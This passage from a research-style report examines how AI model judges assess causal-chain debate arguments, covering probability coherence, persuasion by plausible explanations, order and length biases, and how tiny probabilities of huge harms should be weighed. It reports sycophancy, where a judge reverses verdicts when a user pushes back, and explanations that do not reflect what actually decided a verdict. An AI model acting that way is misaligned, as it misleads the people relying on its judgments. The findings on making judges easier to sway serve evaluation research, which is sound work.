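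Potash asked for each probability in a separate session. Across all question types, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from its own calculation by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The smaller models did much worse when a claim had several parts and the prompt described the sources only in words such as "almost always correct". On those questions, the average mismatch was equivalent to the difference between 50% and about 65% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and between 50% and 69% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

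On claims with several parts, Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their answers about the parts implied, and Gemini tended to give it a lower one. At their strongest, these tendencies were equivalent to giving a claim 55% (Haiku and DeepSeek) or 42% (Gemini) when the answers about its parts implied 50%. Most of the mismatch varied from question to question, so a tester couldn't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount.

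The correct answers suggest that Haiku's estimates for the parts may have been the main problem, even though its tendency resembles the usual human error of overrating conjunctions. In the 32 cases where Haiku contradicted itself most, its direct answer about the whole was usually closer to the truth than the answer derived from its estimates for the parts. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate than its derived ones, but they tended to be too low. These comparisons give little support to the idea that recent models generally overrate conjunctions, though they involve few cases and cover all of Potash's questions, not only those about claims with several parts.

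More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used almost 17,000. When Potash reworded the same question, the wording that led a model to reason more didn't produce more coherent answers than the others. A judge that reasons longer about a chain won't necessarily combine its steps better.

Potash used only questions where the correct probability of the claim itself was between 0.1 and 0.9, so the good results don't show whether the models would rate a chain at 0.0003 or at 0.01. The prompts also supplied all the evidence and defined each part clearly, which is rare in political arguments.

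### Errors in the individual steps

A model that multiplies correctly will still overrate a chain if its step probabilities are too high. *OptimismBench* contains some evidence that they often are. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, in a separate question, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 110% for GPT-5.4 and about 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, and 14 of the 16 models averaged above 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 92%. When the question stated the relevant probability, the totals were exactly 100%.

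Most of the models had totals above 100%, which means they gave too much probability, on average, to whichever outcome the question described. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the total goes up by the same amount whether a model inflates success or failure. The bias is worrying for causal chain arguments because every step describes an event that the judge is asked to believe. If a judge added five percentage points to each step of the subsidy chain, the compound probability would more than triple, from 0.0003 to about 0.0011. The error might be smaller for an unlikely step, though, because the benchmark's scenarios had reasonable probabilities between 20% and 80%.

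The five models that rarely committed the conjunction fallacy on this benchmark did badly when Cho and Koshiyama varied the strength of the evidence. In 96 items, the evidence pointed more and more strongly in one direction, and the probability should have moved steadily with it. The models' estimates went the wrong way 27% to 47% of the time. This test shows inconsistency rather than overestimation, but it suggests that even a judge that obeys the conjunction rule could respond badly to a rebuttal that makes one step less likely.

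The questions in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* look more like the single steps of a causal chain. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 of them by splitting up items from an older test of common sense. In one, a drought occurred in a region, and the rater judges how likely it is that the crops perished. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each rated it 30 times.

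The models' ratings matched people's for very likely and very unlikely results, but differed for the items in between because the models rarely gave middling ratings. GPT-5 gave them more often than the other models did. The models also gave nearly the same rating each time they rated an item, while people's ratings of the same item varied a good deal. A model judge that returns the same step probability 30 times may look certain about a question on which people disagree.

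A judge that avoids probabilities near 0.5 can make a chain seem either more or less likely than it is. If the judge assigns 0.85 to each of five steps that should be at 0.6, the chain's compound probability rises from 0.08 to 0.44. If it assigns 0.15 to each of five steps that should be at 0.4, the compound probability falls from 0.01 to less than 0.0001. An advocate who picks steps that are each slightly more likely than not would gain the most from such a judge.

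Zhu and Griffiths proposed the opposite for older models, whose estimates seemed to be pulled towards 0.5. The tasks and models were different, so both findings may be right. The study by Kamath and colleagues had no correct answers against which to check people's or models' ratings, and people agreed least on the items they rated near the middle. A judge's error on the drought step depends on whether the crops die in 60% of droughts or in 85%.

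## Are model judges swayed by plausible explanations?

Most of the model judges that researchers have tested are more likely to accept a claim, even a false one, when it comes with a plausible explanation. The best judges recognize weak explanations, but a capable writer can still mislead them. Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so applying it to arguments about future wars takes some inference.

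### Changing one feature at a time

To test a judge for bias, researchers change one feature of its input, keep everything else fixed, and count how many verdicts change. If the feature is unrelated to quality, no verdicts should change. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 18% to 28% of verdicts, depending on the model and the set of questions. Making one answer longer changed 21% to 28%, and telling the judge that most people preferred one of them changed 22% to 31%.

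These figures overstate the biases, because a model sometimes changes its verdict on exactly the same text, and Ma and colleagues didn't subtract such cases. They also counted changes in both directions, so some answers may have lost because they were made longer. The earlier estimate for the median judge of 2026, about 10 verdicts in 100, excludes changes that chance would explain.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides newer figures on how the order of arguments affects verdicts. Model judges decided appeal cases after reading an argument for each party, then decided them again with the order reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% to 18%, and GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning in 58%, about as often as a coin toss would. Gemini's 11% could be pure chance. With no arguments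 to read, it gave its usual answer to a case about 90% of the time, so two identical runs might well disagree that often.

Style is harder to isolate because rewording a text can change its meaning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which model judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while people did not. Such a judge may favor an advocate who states a step in a causal chain as fact over one who admits that it has a one in ten chance of happening.

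### Reasoning attached to factual answers

As described earlier, Tu and colleagues found that showing a judge the reasoning behind another model's answer made the small model Qwen3-8B accept far more answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 far fewer. Claude accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, but rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. It seems to have found flaws in the reasoning and counted them against the answer. That is often sensible, but poor reasoning can lead to a right answer, just as an outcome can happen by a route that the advocate never described.

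Qwen3-8B had written that reasoning. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, the judges did much worse. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With Qwen3-8B's reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
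| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Claude doubted 88% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw them alone, but the reasoning overcame most of those doubts, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain its errors. How well a judge resists an explanation therefore depends on which model wrote it as well as on the judge. If the debaters are about as capable as the judge, the last column is probably the better guide.

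The judges had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" without reasoning first. A current model that reasoned before giving a verdict might do better.

To test what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They left the answers unchanged, and about 45% of them were right. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. The judges apparently used the smoothness of the reasoning to judge whether the answer was right. Replacing the sentences with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but four false sentences didn't reliably lower it more than one did.

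GPT-4o still accepted 39% of the answers when the irrelevant sentences came at the end. This could matter for causal chain arguments, because their most doubtful steps often come last. The subsidy chain, for example, starts with a weaker economy, which is easy to believe, and ends with nuclear war. A judge that gives less weight to late faults would rate such a chain too highly. But an irrelevant sentence is a different fault from an improbable step, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost none of the answers, wherever the irrelevant sentences were.

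### A lower bar for acceptance

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help judges tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them more likely to accept any answer. The judges were 14 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. Each judge saw an image such as a chart or a medical scan, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues changed only the explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote.

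On average, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 30% with a plain one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 13% instead of 23%. Fewer mistakes on right answers nearly offset the extra mistakes on wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, too little to reveal the problem on its own.

Cai and colleagues separated the two possibilities with signal detection theory. It measures how well a judge distinguishes right from wrong answers (discriminability) and how much it takes for the judge to accept one (the criterion):

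discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. With the average rates in these formulas, discriminability hardly changes, from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with a plain one, but the criterion drops from −0.46 to −0.84. When Cai and colleagues calculated these separately for each judge, the criterion dropped by 0.39 on average and the average change in discriminability was too small to distinguish from zero, so the explanations had mostly made the judges easier to satisfy.

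The judges became more lenient only when the explanation supported the answer they were grading. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 much stricter. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler was added.

On average, deliberately persuasive arguments lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about the same as plain explanations, which lowered it by 12.7. Among the persuasive arguments, the more rhetorical ones were no more effective than the others. Removing emotional language from a debate speech may therefore do little good if the judge is swayed instead by a clear account of how each step leads to the next.

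Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easier questions, they answered 93% correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation and 77% when shown a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly, but it still rejected 6 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when they came with a persuasive explanation.

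Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of images. The other four commercial models dropped by 4 to 13 points, and the open models dropped by an average of 20. The 14 models did not include the flagship models of late 2026, which may be harder to mislead.

Explanations had a larger effect when they formed one continuous text with the answer, as they usually do in debate speeches and grant proposals. Judges rejected more wrong answers on average when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves before judging, but the benefit varied a lot. The instruction to be conservative raised the rejection rate by 23 points for one model and lowered it by 1 point for another.

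### Arguments for, against and both

A debate judge normally reads a rebuttal too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* compared plausibility ratings given with no argument, with an argument for the answer, with an argument against it, and with both. GPT-4o wrote the arguments. People and 17 older models rated 200 answers to everyday questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Half of the answers were ones the question writers considered correct, and half were wrong options.

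The table shows how much the average rating changed from the condition with no argument. Each figure is the mean for two sets of questions.

| Answer and raters | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option, people | +0.46 | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| Wrong option, OpenAI models | +0.96 | −0.75 | +0.21 |
| Wrong option, other models | +0.87 | −0.46 | +0.26 |
| Correct answer, people | −0.35 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
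| Correct answer, OpenAI models | +0.26 | −1.72 | −0.57 |
| Correct answer, other models | +0.37 | −1.15 | −0.34 |

A supporting argument raised the models' ratings of wrong options by almost a full point, about twice as much as it raised people's ratings. The effect was similar for models from other companies, so a preference for OpenAI's own writing can't explain it. People became less sure of correct answers after reading an argument for them, perhaps because arguing for something obvious suggests it is open to doubt.

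These arguments only described circumstances in which an answer might be true, without adding any facts about the situation, much as someone could say that a dropped glass might bounce if it landed on a trampoline. A rater who hadn't thought of trampolines has a reason to raise the estimate a little. But an increase of nearly a full point is large, since one point separates "technically possible" from "plausible".

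Reading both sides removed most of the increase, but the models still rated wrong options about 0.2 points higher than with no arguments, and they rated correct answers 0.3 to 0.6 points lower. The two-sided exchange moved both ratings towards the middle of the scale. An advocate for an unlikely step could gain from this even if the opponent's reply is just as good, because the exchange makes the step look like an open question. However, we can't convert these ratings into probabilities, and the models are much older than the best judges of late 2026.

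### Checking the links of a chain

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and o1, pairs of causes and effects from online arguments about climate change and asked them to write the steps in between. The models then judged each link by answering two yes-or-no questions, whether A causes B and whether B causes A. A chain counted as intact only if every link got a yes to the first question and a no to the second.

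The models answered yes to most of the forward questions, but also to about half of the reverse ones. Rewording "Does A cause B?" as "Is B caused by A?" changed a fair number of answers, especially for the reversed links. Some of the yes answers to reverse questions were reasonable, because climate processes can run in both directions. For example, warming melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat. The scoring rule would mark such a link as broken even though it is sound.

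Ten master's and doctoral students in communication then assessed 36 of the chains, with four students judging each one. For each pair of a cause and an effect, Allein and colleagues had picked one chain that the models favoured as intact and one that they favoured as broken. By majority, the students judged 27 chains intact, and they disagreed with the models on half of the 36. That agreement is no better than chance, because the models' verdicts were evenly split and would have matched unrelated verdicts about half the time.

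That doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the students barely agreed with each other. Allein and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.084 for whether a chain was intact and 0.035 for whether it was coherent. This makes the majority verdict of four students a poor standard for judging a model, and human ratings may be no better for judging models on other causal chain arguments.

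The yes-or-no questions also leave out how often each cause produces its effect, which a judge needs to know to estimate the compound probability. Allein and colleagues give the example of cold narrowing the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, which causes a stroke, which causes death. A judge could reasonably say yes to every link, but very few cold days kill anyone this way. The share of links judged valid tended to rise with chain length for some models and fall for others.

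Models do seem to resist the textbook slippery slope. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three models rate the logic of short news comments from 1 to 5. Some of the comments contained one of eight common fallacies. Both people and models rated slippery slopes among the lowest of these fallacies. GPT-5.2 rated fallacious comments 2.7 on average and sound ones 3.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash separated them more clearly, at 2.4 and 3.6. The ratings don't show whether the models could name the fallacy, but they fit the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 405B usually kept its correct answers when someone argued against them with a slippery slope.

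A judge has to estimate how likely the steps in a chain are, not just recognise the form of the argument. A debater's chain may not look like a slippery slope, because each link comes with a quotation or a statistic. Some slippery slope arguments are also reasonable, so a judge shouldn't mark down everything that looks like one.

### The judge's own explanation

Many judges write out reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons may have little to do with what decided them, so they may not show whether the judge considered each step of a causal chain. Tapwal and colleagues call it rationalisation bias when a judge produces a convincing explanation based on features that didn't cause its choice.

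Tapwal and colleagues tested whether source labels sway model judges by having them compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. They kept the summaries the same but showed the judge either no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. They then checked whether the verdict changed, and whether the explanation changed even when the verdict didn't. They found that the misleading labels and the empty badges substantially influenced the judges.

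Gemini's written reasons for favouring DeepDebater may therefore not be why it chose that side. To find out whether a judge considered a doubtful step, a tester still has to change the step and see whether the verdict changes. Tapwal and colleagues also had judges write notes with quotations on each criterion, then score the summaries from those notes without editing the notes. This made the judges much less sensitive to the labels.

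### Panels of judges

Whether using several models helps depends on how they work together. Ma and colleagues had a judge give a verdict, read a response from a critic they had encouraged to disagree, and then decide again. After one round, judges were less consistent when the order or length of the answers changed. On one set of questions, for example, the share of cases where DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in both orders fell from 82% to about 72%. Two more rounds didn't restore the lost consistency.

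Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of the drop may be due to random variation. A longer exchange gives the models more chances to reach a different verdict by chance, and the experiment didn't measure how often the verdict would have changed without an edit. In either case, the discussion made the verdicts less dependable.

Results were better when several models judged independently and another model then chose among their verdicts or wrote its own after reading them. On average, this arrangement was about as consistent as a single judge. With four models in the pool, GPT-4o-mini's consistency across changes of order rose from 79% to 85% on one set of questions.

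*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that the usual remedies, such as combining several judges or reversing the order of the answers, can't remove an error that all the judges share. It found that model judges' ratings of a response's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This is an example of models resembling each other more than they resemble people, though noticing length isn't the same as preferring it.

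### Questions with no answer key

Suttle and Lillis designed their legal experiment to work without an answer key. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed and had four models of different ability act as advocates, writing arguments for both parties. Each advocate was equally likely to represent either side, so the merits of the cases should roughly cancel out. If the quality of the argument made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time.

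The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the range was 66% to 79%. A better argument should sometimes win a close case, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The content of the arguments seems to have played some part, because when an advocate argued against a copy of itself, the copy that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

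Some judges were more easily swayed when they heard only one side. Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then showed it an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% to 11% of trials, while Qwen3-32B changed in 81% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in 11% to 18%, but when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first verdict, it changed in 55% to 66%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The increase is a reason not to let an advocate reply after the judge has given a verdict.

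GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was one of the judges least affected by the advocates' skill when it was given both sides' arguments, yet it changed 82% of its verdicts after being given only one side's. It probably couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better and chose almost at random. A judge may therefore be unaffected by skill because it can't compare arguments well, not because it judges independently. Knowledge can even make a judge more responsive to skill. In the minority of set-ups where the results differed significantly between countries, the better advocates mostly had a larger advantage in countries where the models' knowledge of the law was probably best.

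Both possible results in these cases were respectable. A speculative chain can have a compound probability far below 1%, where a small increase in the probability of each step matters much more. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, plain explanations multiplied the average odds of acceptance by about 1.7 for wrong answers and 2.1 for right ones. Suppose an advocate's explanations doubled the odds that a judge gives each step of the subsidy chain. The step probabilities would rise to about 0.67, 0.46, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.18, and their product to 0.0034, which is 11 times the correct 0.0003. Acceptance rates aren't probabilities, so the size of this effect is only a guess. But the judge would still rate four of the five steps as less likely than not, and its answers about them wouldn't look gullible.

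## Does the size of a claimed impact sway a model, and should it?

The size of a claimed impact should sway a judge, but the standard view is that the judge should weight it by the impact's probability. When a prompt states the odds and payoffs of a gamble, many recent models come close to calculating its expected value. Nobody seems to have tested whether they still do this when they have to work out the odds from an argument. Philosophers disagree about what a judge should do when the probabilities are extremely small.

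### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

If options are ranked by expected value, a large enough outcome can make up for any nonzero probability, however small. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter called positronium, which has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. By expected value, the donor should fund the positronium research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same would be true for a finite but large enough number of lives.

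Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any modest good you could have for certain and any probability above zero, some outcome is so good that even that probability of getting it is better than the certain good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states a version for harms, in which for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about exploiting a fanatic. In Kaczmarek's version, from *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. If you give him a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth, his offer saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If you think the chance is far lower, he can easily promise to save more people. A debater can likewise inflate a claimed impact by replacing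 "war" with "extinction".

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that expected value is the right standard. One of his arguments uses a series of small trades. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 14 million of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. To reject the last gamble, you must refuse one of the trades no matter how many lives it adds, or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easy to refuse a trade, but he thinks the other consequences of rejecting fanaticism are more serious.

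### Ways to avoid fanaticism

The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher David Thorstad lists some proposed thresholds in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025): about 1 in 100,000 for the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million for Émile Borel, and 5 in 10¹⁶ for Bradley Monton. The subsidy chain, at 3 in 10,000, is above all of them, so a judge that used any of these thresholds would still have to weigh it in the ordinary way.

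Whether a risk falls below a fixed threshold also depends on how people divide it up. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Condorcet's threshold would let you ignore that risk at each crossing, but crossing that way daily for 70 years would give you almost a one in five chance of injury. A debater could push nearly any danger below a threshold by asking about it one day at a time.

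Monton argues that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for unlikely gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that this argument is less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, whose gambles can average out.

Another approach keeps every probability but limits how much any outcome can count. Suppose a judge counts no disaster as worse than 10 million deaths. The war in the subsidy example would then count as 3,000 expected deaths instead of 30,000, so the vaccination argument, at 9,000, would rank higher. But the judge would have to treat a war that kills 100 million people as no worse than one that kills 10 million. A gradual limit avoids that cut-off, although additional deaths must still eventually count for almost nothing. If the limit applies to the total value of the world, the importance of saving a life today can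 depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which Wilkinson considers absurd.

Kaczmarek would ignore outlandish possibilities rather than improbable ones. He compares the mugger with a warlord who, in return for your pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. He would accept the warlord's offer and refuse the mugger's, even if both had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, whereas the mugger's spell could work only if theories we scarcely believe were true.

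Kaczmarek's rule doesn't let people ignore everything that conflicts with their favourite theory. For example, someone who finds two serious theories of physics equally likely shouldn't switch on a device that would destroy the world according to one and do nothing according to the other. The rule would rarely help a judge dismiss a policy argument either, because governments do fall and alliances do break. It also relies on a measure of how far a possibility is from the actual world, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

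Christian Tarsney recommends a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that allows people to have no settled preference between some safe options and some long shots. That may be reasonable for a person, but it doesn't help a judge that has to name a winner.

### Ordinary precautions against rare disasters

People often take sensible precautions against risks of around one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. Fatal crashes from engine failure are rarer than one in a million flights, yet pilots train for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Astronomers also look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, though the chance of such an impact is about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century.

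According to the post, nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or higher as Pascal's mugging. Not every such risk is a priority, though, because preventing a risk that is a thousand times less likely is worth a thousand times less, other things being equal.

One commenter replied that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. Engineers have long records of engine failures, but a made-up estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter described multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were ten times too high, the product would be 100,000 times too high. A judge estimating a five-step causal chain could easily be in that position. The post's author preferred to lower a poorly supported estimate and then use the lower number as usual.

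A third commenter had seen a related problem in high school policy debates. One side claims that a disaster has a 1% chance. The other side spends a minute arguing it down to 0.1% and another minute arguing it down to 0.01%, then runs out of time. The first side answers that even 0.01% matters because the stakes are so high. The commenter suggested that a judge should consider how fast the estimate was falling and guess where it would have settled with more time.

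### "Even a 1% chance"

Thorstad criticises a similar move in arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. In what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, someone says that a doubtful claim deserves at least a small probability, such as 1%, without giving evidence for it, and then argues that the stakes are high enough for even that probability to support their conclusion.

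Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can invent more high-stakes scenarios. His deliberately silly example is a future in which nobody can ever escape Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Many such scenarios exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities, and we need evidence before giving any one of them even 1%.

He also points out that very high estimates of the future's value often rest on claims that combine several others. For example, a strong version of the "time of perils" hypothesis holds that the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe is perhaps 10–20% this century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of at least 10,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Someone who gave each of these four claims a probability of 1%, conditional on the earlier ones,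 would have to give the combination a probability of 1 in 100 million.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied that he used the 1% only to illustrate that showing a high-stakes hypothesis is unlikely isn't enough to dismiss it. He also considers the time of perils far more credible than the carols.

Yetter-Chappell's logic is right, but it doesn't establish what probability a judge should use. In a debate, "even if there's only a 1% chance" can sound like a concession, but for the subsidy chain, 1% would be 33 times too high.

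### People err in both directions

People sometimes respond to a dreadful outcome with little regard for its probability. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), a magazine article, describes an experiment in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago how much they would pay to avoid a one in a million risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, a tenfold difference in the risk did not change how much people would pay.

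Other people treat small risks as if they were zero. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss except when the chance of losing was 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. Some people then bid nothing, and others bid much more than 4 cents. The same split appeared with a $40 loss, and it persisted through 50 rounds of practice. The average bid hides this split, so tests of model judges should also look at the spread of their answers.

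Wilkinson cites a study of jurors, whose task is closer to judging an argument. The jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. Wilkinson uses such results to argue that we shouldn't trust our intuitions against fanaticism. The results are also a reason not to treat human verdicts as the correct answers when testing a model on improbable catastrophes.

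### What models do with gambles

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value:

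½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum never ends, so the expected value is infinite, but people usually offer only a few dollars to play. Huang and colleagues asked each model to give the most it would pay as a number, and took its median bid at two randomness settings. The median across models was $20 for the 25 that gave finite bids at the low setting, and $10 for the 26 that did at the higher one.

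These bids resembled people's bids, so Huang and colleagues changed the game. In one version, it stopped after 20 flips, which made the expected value exactly $21. In another, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so it could afford at most $100 per play. In other versions, the model was told it had either $100 or $10,000 in total. The table shows how many models bid the mathematical limit. The counts for the changed games also include any infinite or impossible bids.

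| Version of the game | Bid at the limit | Models, low randomness | Models, higher randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Infinite | 3 | 2 |
| At most 20 flips | $21 | 25 | 26 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 | $100 per play | 15 | 13 |
| Stated wealth | All or nearly all of it | 13 | 13 |

A model that bids $21 is giving small probabilities their full weight. More than half of that value comes from prizes of $2,048 or more, and the chance of winning any of them is about 1 in 1,000.

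But the models weren't consistent. Stopping the game after 20 flips only removes the largest prizes, so nobody should pay more for the shorter game. Yet one model bid $10 for the original and $21 for the shorter version. It apparently gave a conventional answer for the original game, whose expected value is infinite, and calculated the expected value for the shorter one, where it is finite.

The bids of $100 per play are also hard to defend, because a player who paid that much 100 times would have only a 1% or 2% chance of breaking even. So about half the models were willing to accept an almost certain loss for a small chance of an enormous prize, which is close to the behaviour that critics of fanaticism worry about.

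Even when asked to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 models still gave finite bids. Telling them to imagine being human left about two-thirds of their response patterns unchanged. The models, which mostly ran with reasoning turned off, included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues excluded several older models that couldn't calculate the game's expected value, so the results may overstate how well models in general do this.

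Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 Americans on simpler choices. They used three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses:

- 100 with a probability of 0.33, or 96 with a probability of 0.34
- 5,000 with a probability of 0.80, or 3,500 for certain
- 7 with a probability of 0.10, or 4 with a probability of 0.20

When choosing between gambles, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like someone who always takes the higher expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5 and were more easily swayed by the order of the options and by whether the prompt described gains or losses. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles where people tend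 not to choose the higher expected payoff.

Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference. But departing from expected payoff isn't always an error, since someone who takes a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000 may dislike risk. This study tested no probability below 0.10, so it can't show how models treat a one in a million chance of catastrophe.

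### When the judge has to supply the odds

A prompt that describes a gamble gives the probabilities, but a judge reading a causal chain argument usually has to estimate them. A judge that chooses strictly by expected value can still go wrong by overestimating the probability of each step, and a huge impact makes the resulting error larger.

Ge and colleagues came slightly closer to this harder task by showing the models lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of stating the odds. The choices of the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved sharply away from expected payoff, while those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed much less. But the models could still estimate the odds by counting how often each payoff had occurred, which isn't possible for a war that has never happened.

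*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities of loss. When the probabilities were ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance, and those willing to pay offered more. If model judges react the same way, tests with stated odds will underestimate how strongly a catastrophic claim affects them.

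Some scholars, such as the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, doubt that such events have usable probabilities. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, quotes their view that we can discuss nuclear annihilation "only in terms of stories". Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers still have to choose, and every choice assumes something about how likely the danger is. The same applies to a judge that must give a verdict. Phillips-Robins also wants government agencies to justify their decisions in words, because calculations with tiny probabilities and enormous harms are too fragile to rely on alone.

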